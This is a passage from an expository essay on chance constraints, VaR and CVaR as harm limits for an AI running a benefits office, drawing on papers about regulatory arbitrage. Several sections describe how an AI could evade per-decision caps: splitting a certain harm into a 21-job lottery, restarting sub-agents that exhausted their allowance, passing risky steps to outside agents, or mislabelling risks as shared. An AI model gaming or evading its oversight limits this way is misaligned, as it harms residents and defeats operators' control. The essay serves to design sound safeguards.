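The database version is the safest of the three by VaR but the most dangerous by CVaR. With a cap of 50, the steady and database versions pass on VaR, but only the steady version passes on CVaR or the worst case. With a cap of 250, all three pass on CVaR, but the database version still fails on the worst case.

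The last four rows matter morally even if only each person's own risk counts. Every resident faces a 1% risk throughout, but a wrongful cut-off is worse for each person affected when many others need help at the same time. Even someone who shares Nozick's view that persons are separate could accept this reason for caring about the extremes.

### One constraint or many

A chance constraint can apply to several requirements separately or together. *Individual* constraints would limit each resident's chance of being wrongly cut off, while a *joint* constraint would limit the chance that at least one resident is wrongly cut off.

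The risk of breaking at least one limit can be much higher than the risk of breaking any particular one. *Chance Constraints*, from Operations Research Models and Methods' online textbook, gives the example of a plan that must stay within five limits whose true values vary at random. Keeping the risk of breaking each limit at 10% lowers the plan's value from about 125 to about 95. Yet in 1,000 simulations, the plan broke at least one limit 38% of the time, close to the 41% that theory gives for independent limits (1 − 0.9^5). When each limit was allowed a 20% risk, the plan broke at least one 65% of the time.

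Joint constraints are usually much harder to solve, so designers often use individual ones instead. They can choose safe individual limits with Bonferroni's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. For example, to limit the joint risk of five constraints to at most 10%, a designer can allow each one a 2% chance of failure, however the failures are related.

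In the office example, converting a joint limit into individual limits rules out a version that meets the joint limit. Each resident's risk is 1% in all three versions, but the chance that anybody suffers a wrongful cut-off is 100% in the steady version, 10% in the batch version and 1% in the database version. To keep this joint risk at 5%, the office could allow each of the 1,000 residents a risk of 0.005%, which is the same as a total budget of 0.05 expected violations. In the database version, each resident's risk is 200 times that allowance, although the joint risk is well under 5%.

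Used alone, a joint constraint against any violation would permit only the database version. Such a constraint gives an optimizer an incentive to make its errors coincide, for example by moving every file into one database.

### Finding the best policy within a limit

Solvers work best when the feasible policies form a *convex* set, meaning that any blend of two feasible policies is also feasible. If the objective is well behaved too, a solver can improve its answer step by step without getting stuck at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

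Chance constraints usually break this condition. Suppose the office keeps its files in two databases that never fail together, each with a 4% chance of failing in a given year. The office assigns a share *x* of its checking staff to the first database and the rest to the second. If the first fails, 200 × (1 − *x*) residents lose their payments, and if the second fails, 200 × *x* do. The expected number of residents who lose their payments in a year is eight for any *x*.

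With all the staff on one database, only that database's failure can cut off more than 50 people, so the risk is 4%, within the 5% limit. With the staff divided equally, either failure cuts off 100, and the risk is 8%. The office may therefore put at least three quarters of its staff on either database, but it can't choose a more even split, so the feasible set is in two pieces. This can happen because a chance constraint requires only that enough scenarios turn out well, no matter which ones. Each sufficient group of scenarios has its own set of policies that satisfy the constraint, and the union of these sets is rarely convex.

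The chance constraint allows the office to leave half of the files unprotected but not to protect both halves equally. CVaR ranks these two options the other way. At the 5% level, it is 160 with all the staff on one database and 100 with an equal split. A CVaR cap of 120 would allow an unbroken range of splits, with anywhere from one third to two thirds of the staff on either database.

In one important case a chance constraint has an exact and convex equivalent. Suppose the office decides how many cases of each kind to automate, written as a list *x*, and the harm per case follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with averages μ and covariances Σ. The total harm is then also normal, with average μᵀ*x* and standard deviation √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*), and the constraint becomes:

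μᵀ*x* + *z* √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*) ≤ τ

The number *z* depends only on α, and is 1.645 for 5%. At that level, if the average harm is 10 and the limit is 50, the standard deviation can be at most 24.3. The lecture notes *Chance constraints* derive an equivalent formula and show that it is convex if the allowed chance of violation is at most one half.

The formula is accurate only when losses are close to normally distributed. The batch version has a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives a VaR of about 59, when the true value is 100. For the database version, it gives about 174, when the true value is zero. Losses are close to normal when they come from many small, independent errors rather than a few large, shared failures.

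Without a convenient distribution, designers can work from samples. Say the office simulates 1,000 years. For each simulated year *i*, the solver gets a yes/no variable *v*ᵢ, which is 1 if it gives up on keeping that year within the limit:

harm in year *i* ≤ 50 + 950 × *v*ᵢ, with at most 5% of the *v*ᵢ equal to 1

The limit is 50 when *v*ᵢ is 0 and 1,000 when it is 1. Since there are only 1,000 residents, the higher limit has no effect. The solver must find both the best policy and the best years in which to lift the limit, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 years out of 1,000. Good solvers avoid checking most of them, but the yes/no variables can still make a large problem impractical to solve.

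*Chance constraints* describes a variant that avoids them by capping the average amount by which harm exceeds the limit. Above 50, that average excess is zero for the steady version, 5 for the batch version and 9.5 for the database version. A cap on CVaR uses the same kind of excess, but lets the solver choose the level *s* from which to measure it:

*s* + (1/α) × (average over the simulated years of max(harm − *s*, 0)) ≤ τ

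If the harm in each simulated year is a convex function of the policy's settings, the whole constraint is convex too. Engineers often cap CVaR instead of imposing the chance constraint directly, because the cap guarantees that the chance constraint holds. Tasche reports a result that supports this choice. CVaR is the smallest *coherent* measure that depends only on the distribution of harm and never falls below VaR. A coherent measure meets four conditions, including subadditivity (a whole never gets a higher value than the sum of its parts). CVaR can still be very cautious. In the example with two databases, it is at least 100 for every division of staff, so a cap of 50 would leave the office with no feasible choice.

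The *scenario approach*, which the Italian engineers Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, requires the policy to stay within the limit in every sampled year, and then calculates how far this protects against years outside the sample. For a convex problem with *k* adjustable settings, it is enough to draw

*N* ≥ (2/α) × (*k* + ln(1/δ))

samples. The risk of exceeding the limit is then at most α, except for a probability δ that the sample was misleading. Suppose the office's AI has ten adjustable settings, α is 5% and δ is 0.1%. Then *N* must be at least 40 × (10 + 6.91), or 677 simulated years. Reducing δ to one in a million raises this only to 953, but reducing α to 0.1% raises it to 33,816.

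The bound holds for any distribution of harm, as long as the samples come from the true one. But the method is stricter than the chance constraint it approximates. A sample of 677 years has a 99.9% chance of including at least one database failure, so the policy would have to stay under 50 even in a year with a failure, although the chance constraint tolerates a failure that rare. Some versions discard some of the samples but need a larger *N*. The basic theorem cannot be used for large neural networks, because their training problems are not convex and the required sample size grows with the number of settings, which can run to billions.

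### Chance constraints on language models

Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a new task, often weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests. Entesari and Fazlyab limit this effect with a chance constraint. They measure the model's loss on a set of safety examples, which rises as the model becomes less likely to give the approved answer. The constraint allows the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

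Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but a count of violations jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each count of 0 or 1 with a ramp, max(1 + β × (rise − τ), 0), which is never lower than the count. For τ = 0.1 and β = 10, the settings in their main experiments, the ramp simplifies to ten times the rise in loss, or zero where the loss fell. The constraint then limits the average rise to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This is also the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression with *s* fixed at zero. At these settings, the method therefore limits an average, although it is presented as an alternative to doing so. The limit is stricter than one on an ordinary average because improvements on some examples can't offset rises on others.

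In the tests, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful exchanges. Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, initially gave harmful replies to 35% of 700 test prompts, as judged by an automatic classifier. After training on a sentiment task, it did so for 55% without the constraint and 34% with it. Llama 3.1 8B went from 79% to 91% without the constraint and to 78% with it. The method kept each model close to where it started, as intended. But it only limits deterioration, so a model that answers most harmful prompts harmfully can still meet the constraint. The constraint also reduced accuracy on a harder task, grade-school mathematics, where Qwen reached 27% with it and 63% without.

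Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, a method they first released in 2025, place the constraint on the model's outputs instead. Their system can wrap around any AI model. In the version for text, it works like this:

1. The language model writes 16 candidate replies.
2. A smaller model, the safety classifier, labels each one harmful or harmless.
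3. The system estimates the probability that a reply with the label "harmless" is in fact harmful.
4. If this probability is within the user's threshold, the system may choose among the replies with that label. If no reply qualifies, it gives a standard refusal.

The third step relies on what Kim and colleagues call internal test data, a collection of texts whose true status the system already knows. It runs the classifier on them and counts how often harmful and harmless texts get each label. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it needs:

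P(harmful | passed) = P(passed | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(passed)

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful, and the classifier passes 1% of the harmful replies and 90% of the harmless ones. Harmful replies then make up 0.001/0.811, or about 0.12%, of those that pass, which is slightly over a threshold of 0.1%.

Because the same test data also help train the classifier, these counts could make the risk look lower than it is. Kim and colleagues correct for this by adding a safety margin to the classifier's scores. If a slightly different score would have let a harmful test text pass, the system counts that text as having passed. Under conditions they describe as mild, this makes the estimate an upper bound on the true risk.

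The margin doesn't cover errors in the other input, P(harmful), which the user supplies. With the same classifier, a user who assumes that 5% of replies are harmful gets a risk of 0.06%, and the system passes. If attackers push the true share to 50%, the real risk is 1.1%. An operator could thus meet the threshold by assuming a low enough rate of harm, without changing the system. The estimate is also the same for every reply that the classifier passes, including any kind of harmful reply that it always misses.

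Kim and colleagues tested the framework in three settings. In one, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. With ten million labelled examples, the framework had three collisions in ten million actions, while a standard method that caps the average number of collisions had between 1,000 and 3,000 at the same level of performance. In another, a production-planning task where a violation meant continuing to produce when demand was too low, the framework earned more revenue than the alternatives.

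The text experiments used OPT-1.3B, an old and small language model. The framework made its replies safer than those of the unfiltered model and kept the rate of violations below the set thresholds. Compared with plain filters that lacked the safety margin and special training method, it beat one version but was only competitive with another. Ordinary filtering may therefore account for much of the gain. Another AI model labeled the internal test data, so "harmless" in those results means that this model classified the text as harmless.

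The robot result probably depends heavily on having plenty of data, since a simulator can produce unlimited labelled examples. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on how many labelled examples are enough to keep both kinds of classification error below a given level. The bound grows as the error level to the power −2*n*, where *n* is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error level multiplies the bound by 2^20, or about a million. Actual needs may be far lower, but an office with records of only a few hundred wrongful cut-offs shouldn't expect to match the simulator's results. The framework also needs a default action known to be safe, such as refusing for a chatbot or braking for a robot. The office could continue the payment by default, provided that its systems don't let payments lapse by mistake.

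### Counting violations or grading them

So far every wrongful cut-off has counted as one, whether the resident lost three days' money or six months'. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, describes three rules for a language model whose answers can fail in several ways. The strictest rule counts an answer as a violation if it fails in any way. A graded rule gives each kind of failure a weight, sums the weights of an answer's failures to get its severity *C*, and requires P(*C* > τ) ≤ ε. When τ is zero, this is the same as the strictest rule, which counts all violations equally. The third rule ranks the constraints and checks the less important ones only after the answer has met those above them.

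Mohandas's experiments covered only the counting rule. The procedure draws several answers to the same question, checks them automatically, and replies only once the checks show with enough confidence that the violation rate is below the limit. It accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. But the limit was 40%, which is far too loose for a right. The reported figures also don't fit the stated method. At that limit, the formula requires at least 17 answers to accept a question, even if all of them are correct, but the average for easy questions was 9.3.

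For the office, the difference between counting and grading shows up in what a single resident faces in a year:

| What the resident faces | Chance of a violation | Average days without money | CVaR at 5%, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing 3 days | 1% | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 1% chance of losing 180 days | 1% | 1.8 | 36 |
| 60% chance of losing 3 days | 60% | 1.8 | 3 |

The first two rows are equal by count, and the third is sixty times worse. The last two have the same average. Most people would probably choose the third row over the second, and CVaR is the only one of these measures that ranks the third as better.

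Whether to count violations or grade them by severity depends on what the right protects. Some rights are either violated or not. If residents have a right to a hearing before the office stops a payment, each of them either had one or did not. The right not to be killed is similar. A cap on the probability of a violation suits such rights. Other rights protect something that a person can lose more or less of, such as income, health or privacy. If designers only count violations of these rights, an optimizer has no reason to keep a violation small once it has happened. The office's AI could then leave a wrongly closed case waiting for six months without any further penalty.

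Grading harm by severity again allows trade-offs between people if the office adds severity up across them. On a scale of total days lost, 180 residents who each go one day without money count the same as one resident who goes 180 days without it, so an optimizer may trade one for the other. Nozick's argument allows such a trade within one person's life but not between people. It therefore seems reasonable to grade harm by each person's own total and apply the limit to each person separately.

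CVaR can single out severe violations only if α is smaller than the chance of a violation. If α is larger, the worst fraction α of cases includes all the violations, and CVaR is the average cost divided by α. In the second row, with α = 5%, that is 1.8/0.05 = 36 days. A CVaR cap at 5% is then equivalent to an expected-cost limit. At α = 0.1%, CVaR is 180 days in the second row and 3 days in the other two.

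The office could also use two chance constraints for each resident, such as a 1% limit on any wrongful cut-off and a 0.01% limit on one that lasts more than 14 days. These are easier to explain to residents and to a court than an average over the worst thousandth of cases. But a severity threshold ignores differences in severity on either side of it. Under the second limit, an AI that has wrongly stopped a payment would have a reason to restore it by day 14, but no reason to restore it on day two.

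## Testing the limit against splitting

The measures compared so far describe the office's conduct as a whole, but someone usually has to check it one decision or one software agent at a time. This makes it possible to evade the limit by splitting the risk. Financial regulators have long faced this problem. They require banks and insurers to hold capital in proportion to measured risk, and a firm that wants to hold less can divide its business among subsidiaries.

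### What a firm can gain by dividing its risk

Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, defines the *regulatory arbitrage* of a risk measure ρ as the amount by which a firm can lower its total measured risk through division alone. The firm may divide its risk *X* into any number of parts, as long as they add up to *X*:

arbitrage(*X*) = ρ(*X*) − the lowest reachable value of ρ(*X*₁) + … + ρ(*X*ₙ)

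If ρ is subadditive, the sum is never below ρ(*X*), so the arbitrage is always zero. Otherwise, some division brings the sum below ρ(*X*). For VaR, Wang proves that the arbitrage is infinite for every risk and at every level.

A lottery shows how splitting can defeat a limit on each decision. Suppose the office's AI would score higher by closing the case of a resident who is certainly entitled to payment, but no decision may carry more than a 5% chance of a violation. The AI sets up 21 small jobs and draws a number from 1 to 21. The job with that number stops the payment, and the others do nothing. Before the draw, each job has a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of causing the violation, so each one passes. The AI runs all 21, and the resident is certain to lose the money.

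| | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 0 | 0.95 |
| Sum over the 21 jobs | 0 | 20 |
| The whole plan | 1 | 1 |

VaR is zero for every job because the chance of a violation is below 5%. For one job, violations make up 4.76 of the worst 5 percentage points of outcomes, so the CVaR is 0.95.

Twenty jobs at exactly 5% each would also pass. Under the office's actual cap of 0.1%, the AI would need 1,000 jobs for each violation. Since it makes 10,000 decisions a year, it could carry out ten violations of its choice in that time without any decision exceeding the cap.

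This can happen without anyone designing a lottery. The old payment system created one by accident, because exactly one of the 1,000 residents depended on it and nobody knew who.

The trick depends on what information the checks use. If they use the result of the draw, one job has a 100% chance of causing the violation and fails. Running the jobs in sequence can also lead to a failed check, provided that each check takes account of earlier results. If the first job turns out harmless, the second has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the violation, which just passes. If the second is harmless too, the third has a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, and fails. But many harms are discovered late. A resident may not report a missing payment for weeks, and by then all 21 jobs have run.

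So far, division has only brought the measured risk down to zero. Side bets can lower it without limit, which makes the arbitrage infinite. Suppose a firm makes 21 bets, one for each number in the draw. Each bet earns 5 points if its number doesn't come up and loses 100 if it does. Exactly one number comes up, so 20 bets earn a total of 100 points, one loses 100, and the firm always breaks even. But VaR at 5% leaves out each bet's 4.8% chance of losing, so each bet measured separately counts as a safe gain of 5 points, and the 21 measurements add up to a gain of 105. The firm could add these bets to any business without changing its real risk, and raise the stakes until the measured total was as low as it liked.

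*Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (Righi and Moresco, 2020) uses a weighted version of this construction. At the 1% level, which the paper cites as the Basel standard for bank capital, the construction takes 101 bets plus the original business, or 102 parts in total.

The office's AI could hide its whole risk this way but gain nothing more, because a count of wrongful cut-offs can't fall below zero. It could gain more if the designers let good outcomes subtract from the count.

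### Hiding an insurer's losses

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires each company to hold enough capital to avoid ruin over the next 12 months in at least 199 cases out of 200. This amounts to a VaR requirement at the 0.5% level. Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, constructs a network of companies that meets the requirement while hiding almost all of its possible losses. Suppose an insurer will lose somewhere between €10 million and €500 million next year:

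1. The insurer ranks the possible outcomes by the size of the loss and divides them into 200 bands, each with a probability of 0.5%.
2. It sets up 200 companies and assigns one band to each.
3. Under binding contracts, every company pays €50,000 whatever happens, which covers the €10 million that the group loses even in the best case.
4. If the outcome falls in a company's band, that company also pays everything above €10 million.

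Each company has a 0.5% chance of paying more than €50,000, so its VaR is €50,000. The 200 requirements add up to €10 million, which is the network's loss in the best possible year, although it could still lose €500 million. Weber proves that the construction works for any measure that ignores a fixed share of the worst cases, once the shares ignored for the separate companies add up to 100%. If companies can also take on unlimited debts, transfers like the side bets can lower the total requirement without limit. Weber considers this less relevant in practice, because limits on debt would probably rule it out.

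Splitting a risk among only a few units also weakens a VaR limit. *Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts, Liu and Wang, 2017) proves that if a firm divides a risk among *n* units and the regulator measures each one by VaR at level α, the lowest total VaR the firm can reach is the VaR of the whole at level *n* × α. Two units therefore double the probability of harm that the rule tolerates. The batch version of the office's AI, which cuts off 100 residents in one year out of ten, has a VaR of 100 at the 5% level. If one unit answers for batches processed from January to June and another for the rest of the year, and a faulty batch is equally likely in either half, each unit has a 5% chance of cutting off 100 people and a VaR of zero.

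A split like this is fragile. If the true chance of a faulty batch is 10.2% instead of 10%, each unit's risk is 5.1%, and its VaR jumps from zero to 100. Embrechts, Liu and Wang show more generally that, for losses that vary continuously, no optimal division under VaR is robust to small errors in the model. An optimizer that pushes every part up to its cap may therefore appear to comply by a wide margin when a slight misjudgment of the risk would put it in serious breach. Leaving some slack, such as by using 21 jobs where 20 would do, makes the split more robust.

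### Assessing the group as a whole

The obvious remedy is to assess the whole group at once. Transfers between its members then cancel out, so the group gains nothing by splitting, even under VaR. Solvency II essentially requires this for insurance groups, but Weber doubts that it fully solves the problem.

An insurer could escape group assessment by building a network of companies with several owners each, some of them outside Europe, that the law doesn't classify as a group. VaR gives it a reason to do so, because assessing the companies separately can lower the total capital requirement. Under a subadditive measure, separate assessment never requires less capital than joint assessment, so the insurer has an incentive to be assessed jointly.

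A network may not need a central owner to divide a loss this way. Embrechts and colleagues model a market in which independent firms trade pieces of a total loss, and each tries to minimize its own capital requirement. Each firm's share must be between zero and the total loss. Under certain conditions, trading leads them to the same division that a single owner would choose. If every firm uses VaR, and the chance of any loss is no greater than the sum of the firms' levels, the price of passing on a loss falls to zero, because no firm will pay to get rid of a risk that is zero by its own measure.

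Weber's last objection would remain even if every country assessed groups as a whole. The companies in a group are separate legal persons with limited liability, so a group can move losses into one subsidiary, let it fail and leave outside creditors unpaid. A consolidated balance sheet doesn't show that this could happen. Weber therefore argues that joint assessment should come with joint liability, making the group liable for its subsidiaries' debts.

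Cetorelli and Kundu (2026), in *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, found that after the Basel III capital rules took effect in 2015, US bank holding companies moved equity out of their lightly regulated subsidiaries and into their banks. Those banks built up 5 to 8 percentage points more excess capital than comparable independent banks, while each group's total equity did not change. In the subsidiaries outside the banking rules, capital ratios fell and loan quality worsened. Cetorelli and Kundu estimate that 4% to 6% of the holding companies would use up their capital buffers if those subsidiaries suffered losses on the scale of 2008 and their parents rescued them. This move was simpler than Weber's because it exploited unequal rules rather than a flaw in VaR, but it shows that a group can look safer in the part regulators check most closely without becoming safer overall.

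### Why CVaR is subadditive

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) give a few-line proof in *Expected Shortfall*. Suppose the office has a north branch and a south branch, and simulates 40 equally likely years, so the worst 5% is two years. The north branch wrongly cuts off 60 and 40 people in its two worst years, so its CVaR is 50. The south branch wrongly cuts off 50 and 30 people in its two worst years, so its CVaR is 40.

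Now take the whole office's two worst years. The north branch can't have cut off more than 100 people in those years, because 100 is its total for its own worst two. Likewise, the south branch can't have cut off more than 80. The office therefore cut off at most 180 people in those years, or 90 a year on average, which is the sum of the branches' CVaRs. The same argument works for any number of branches and simulated years.

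The CVaR of the whole reaches the full 90 only if the branches have their worst years together, and is otherwise lower. With VaR, the risk of the whole can exceed the sum of the branches' risks, as the lottery showed. Acerbi and Tasche point out that if a bank uses VaR to set capital for each branch separately, the total may be far too small for the bank as a whole.

Wang extends the point to a large family of measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, and shows that those free of regulatory arbitrage are exactly the coherent ones, such as CVaR. Some other convex measures assign small risks disproportionately low values, and these allow a limited amount of arbitrage.

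### Why the parts must share one total

Subadditivity guarantees only that the parts' values add up to at least the value of the whole. Someone still has to calculate that sum and compare it with a single fixed limit.

Suppose losing a full monthly payment counts as a harm of 1, and the office caps the CVaR of each decision at 0.1. The AI withholds a tenth of the payment in each of ten decisions. The CVaR of a certain harm is the harm itself, so each decision has a CVaR of 0.1 and passes, but the resident gets nothing that month. The ten CVaRs add up to 1, the same as the CVaR of losing the whole payment, as the theorem requires, but the office sets no limit on the total.

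The lottery also gets past such a cap if it is split among enough jobs. With 21 jobs, each has a CVaR of 0.95 and fails. With 200 jobs, each has a 0.5% chance of causing the violation and a CVaR of 0.1, so all of them pass. The CVaRs add up to 20 in both cases, and making the jobs smaller never lowers that sum. A limit of 0.1 on the sum would block the plan, however many jobs it used.

Under capital rules, a firm with ten subsidiaries has to find capital for all ten, so its owners must fund the total even if nobody calculates it. With a cap on each of an AI's decisions, meeting the cap for one decision doesn't reduce the allowance for the next, and splitting a decision gives each part its own full allowance. An AI developer who replaces VaR with CVaR because banks did so, but keeps a separate cap for each decision, has therefore copied only half of the protection.

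To work without a shared total, a test would have to ensure that any collection of parts that pass separately also passes as a whole. Coherent solvency tests do this for companies. Some of them give a company no credit for its surplus, so large profits in good years can't excuse a failure to pay in bad ones. This resembles a rule that benefits to others can't excuse a violation. *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage* (Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić, 2015) shows that every coherent test of this kind forbids all failures in some set of scenarios and imposes no limit in the others.

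The same reasoning applies to rights. If a harm of 0.1 in some scenario passes a test, and any combination of passing harms also passes, then ten such harms must pass, and so must 10,000. The test therefore allows either no harm in that scenario or any amount. Designers who want to allow a little harm but not a lot cannot let each part pass or fail on its own. A cap on the CVaR of the total harm allows a little, but it works only if all the parts share the cap.

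### Adding up plain probabilities

A budget can also add up the probability of a violation in each part. However the AI splits a course of action, this sum can't be less than the probability of a violation in the whole. This is the *union bound*, also called Bonferroni's inequality. It holds because the sum counts each possible future once for every violation in it, and so counts each bad future at least once. The probabilities for the 21 jobs add up to 100%, far over a total budget of 5%.

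Embrechts and colleagues prove a version for VaR, which also covers the amount of harm. If each part *i* exceeds a level *x*ᵢ with probability at most αᵢ, then the total exceeds the sum of the levels with probability at most the sum of the αᵢ. This holds because the total can't exceed that sum unless at least one part exceeds its own level. Suppose the probability that the office cuts off more than 50 people must be at most 5%. The office could meet this limit by requiring that each of five units have at most a 1% probability of cutting off more than 10 people. If each unit were allowed a 5% probability instead, the probability for the whole office could reach 25%.

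The price is that the sum can be much higher than the true risk of the whole. How much higher depends on how the risks are related. In the table, 21 decisions each have a 1 in 21 chance of one violation:

| How the 21 risks are related | Chance of at least one violation | CVaR of the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, so that exactly one occurs | 100% | 1 |
| Independent | 64% | 3.4 |
| One shared cause, so that all occur or none | 4.8% | 20 |
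| *Sum over the 21 decisions, in every case* | *100%* | *20* |

Adding probabilities gives the exact chance of a violation when violations never coincide, but overstates it by a factor of 21 when they always do. Adding CVaRs gives the exact combined CVaR when violations always coincide, but overstates it by a factor of 20 in the lottery. Neither sum understates the combined risk, however the individual risks are related, so a designer who doesn't know the relationship can rely on either.

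Adding probabilities only slightly overstates the total risk when the individual risks are small and independent. Ten decisions at 0.1% each add up to 1%, and the true chance of at least one violation is 0.996%. The sum overstates the total risk much more when the risks share a cause, as in the database version of the office's AI. If all 21 decisions rely on one database, a total budget of 5% allows the AI to make only one of them.

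Whether that is too cautious depends on what the limit is for. The sum of the probabilities is too cautious only as an estimate of the chance that anything goes wrong. It is also the expected number of violations, which is one in every row of the table. A database failure that harms 21 people is worse than one that harms a single person, and if each person's right matters, it seems fair to count all 21 against the limit.

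An office that does want to limit that chance could group the decisions that depend on the same database and count the failure once. But if grouping lowers the total risk counted, the AI benefits from describing unrelated risks as having a common cause. The evidence for grouping should therefore come from a source the AI can't influence, such as the office's own records of past failures.

### How far the comparison with firms holds

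Splitting takes a firm some effort. Weber's network needs 200 companies and contracts that cover every outcome, and Weber leaves to future research how to base these contracts on quantities that managers can't easily manipulate. *Risk Sharing for Capital Requirements with Multidimensional Security Markets* (Liebrich and Svindland, 2018) studies how a firm would best divide its losses when dividing them costs money. An AI system can start another sub-agent, open another account or break a task into more steps with almost no effort or expense, so the theorems may in this respect describe AI systems better than they describe insurers.

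They show only that such a division exists, not that any particular AI would find it. But an AI could find one without planning to deceive, because a training process that rewards benefits and penalizes only failed checks will favour whatever way of dividing the work passes.

The comparison is weaker about who bears the loss. Contracts decide which company pays in Weber's network, but in the office the same resident goes without money whichever agent's log records the decision. Dividing the work among agents therefore doesn't get around a limit on each resident's total risk from all sources. To stay within that limit, the AI would have to spread the risk over many residents, and a budget on the total across all residents would include that risk.

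Weber's doubts about consolidation apply more directly. A shared budget covers only the agents on the operator's list, and an AI might hand a risky step to another company's agent, much as an insurer might use a company outside Europe. Even the agents on the list could defeat separate caps without a coordinator, if each passed risky tasks to whichever agent had allowance left. And an AI could shut down a sub-agent that had used up its allowance and start a fresh one, as a group can let a subsidiary fail. Under a counterpart to joint liability, the parent system's budget would keep every charge from its sub-agents, including those that no longer exist, and the operator would have to enforce this while the agents were running.

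## Testing the limit against rare and very large harms

A shared cap on the CVaR of the total stops an optimizer from hiding harm by splitting it. But it can still allow a single act with a small chance of enormous harm if the act usually does some good and the designers subtract that good from the harm.

### A risk that passes at any size

Suppose the office caps *net* harm, which is the number of residents who wrongly lose a payment minus the number who receive one they were owed but would otherwise have missed. Its AI finds a shortcut for matching files. With probability 99.5%, the shortcut gets one more resident paid, a gain of 1. With probability 0.5%, it mixes up the files and wrongly cuts off eight people, a harm of 8. The worst 5% of cases consist of that 0.5% and another 4.5% in which one resident gains:

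CVaR at 5% = (0.5% × 8 − 4.5% × 1) / 5% = −0.1

The result is negative, so the shortcut passes even a cap of zero. If the AI applies it on 100 times the scale, so that it either helps 100 people or cuts off 800, the CVaR is −10. The shortcut passes at any scale, and the largest version counts as the safest under this measure. The AI could also add ten wrongful cut-offs that are certain to happen to the version with a CVaR of −10, and the whole plan would still pass, with a CVaR of zero.

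If gains earn no credit, the 4.5% of cases in which someone gains count as zero. The CVaR is then 0.5% × 8 / 5% = 0.8, and it rises to 80 for the version that is 100 times larger. A cap of 1 would let the AI use the shortcut at 1.25 times its original size and no more. The hole in the first limit therefore comes from netting gains against harm. (Once gains earn no credit, the cap has to be above zero, because a CVaR of zero on harm alone would mean no chance of harm at all.)

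### Agents that do not bear their losses

Some traders have a reason to seek this kind of risk, because they share the profits through a bonus but lose at most a job and a reputation if they ruin the bank. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, modelled such traders as people for whom each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. They proved that, in a standard model of an options market, these traders can come as close as they like to the highest satisfaction their preferences allow, with or without a cap on VaR or CVaR.

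The proof uses a payoff with the same shape as the office's shortcut. A trader could create one by selling insurance for a premium of 1 and promising to pay 9 if an event with a probability of 0.5% occurs. The trader then either gains 1 or loses 8. A cap of zero on CVaR at 5% allows larger losses as the event becomes rarer. With a gain of 1, the trader may lose up to 9 with probability 0.5%, 99 with probability 0.05%, or 999 with probability 0.005%. If the pain of a loss equals its square root, the expected pain falls from 0.015 to 0.005 to 0.0016, so the trader prefers the rarest and largest loss.

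An AI under a constraint is in much the same position as the trader, because its objective counts only benefits and harm affects its choices only through the cap. An AI trained with a penalty for harm would also resemble the trader if the penalty stopped growing at some maximum.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, identified exactly when such a cap fails. They call a position *X* a *ρ-arbitrage* for a risk measure ρ if it costs nothing to acquire, has no measured risk and might bring a gain:

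price(*X*) ≤ 0, ρ(*X*) ≤ 0 and P(*X* > 0) > 0

If the office's shortcut needs no extra resources, it is a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR at 5%.

Armstrong and Brigo test a limit against the worst case for a risk manager, a trader who counts gains in full and losses as zero. A limit is *ineffective* if this trader can obey it and still reach any expected gain, however large, on any budget. They prove that if ρ is a coherent risk measure and traders can buy unlimited quantities at fixed prices, a cap on ρ at any level is ineffective exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

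One direction of the proof takes a single line. Let *Y* be any position that obeys the cap, and add λ units of the ρ-arbitrage *X*:

ρ(*Y* + λ*X*) ≤ ρ(*Y*) + λρ(*X*) ≤ ρ(*Y*)

The first step holds because a coherent measure is subadditive and *positively homogeneous*, which means doubling a position doubles its measured risk. The second holds because ρ(*X*) is zero or less. Since the cost doesn't rise either, the trader can increase λ without limit. Conversely, suppose a cap of *c* is ineffective. Then the trader can find a position that obeys the cap, has a large expected gain and pays the trader at least *c* up front. Setting that money aside lowers the measured risk to zero or less, and the result is a ρ-arbitrage.

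Armstrong and Brigo attribute the problem to positive homogeneity, which means that if a position has a risk of −0.1, a position 100 times as large has a risk of −10. Every coherent risk measure, including CVaR, has this property.

The problem also arises for agents that count their losses in full, such as the investors maximizing ordinary expected return in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2021). The office's shortcut would tempt them too, because its average net benefit is 0.995 − 0.04 = 0.955 and grows with scale. Herdegen and Khan use the term ρ-arbitrage for a market in which no portfolio is efficient, so an investor can always improve return or measured risk without worsening the other. In the strong form, expected return rises without limit while measured risk falls without limit.

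They proved that no positively homogeneous measure can rule this out in advance unless it is as strict as a limit on the worst case. For any weaker measure, there is a market that offers no free and riskless profit but has the strong form of ρ-arbitrage. Tightening CVaR from the 5% level to 0.1% would therefore not solve the problem in general. It would stop the original shortcut, but another that gained 1 with probability 99.99% and did harm of 8 with probability 0.01% would again have a CVaR of −0.1.

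### Looking for the hole in a real market

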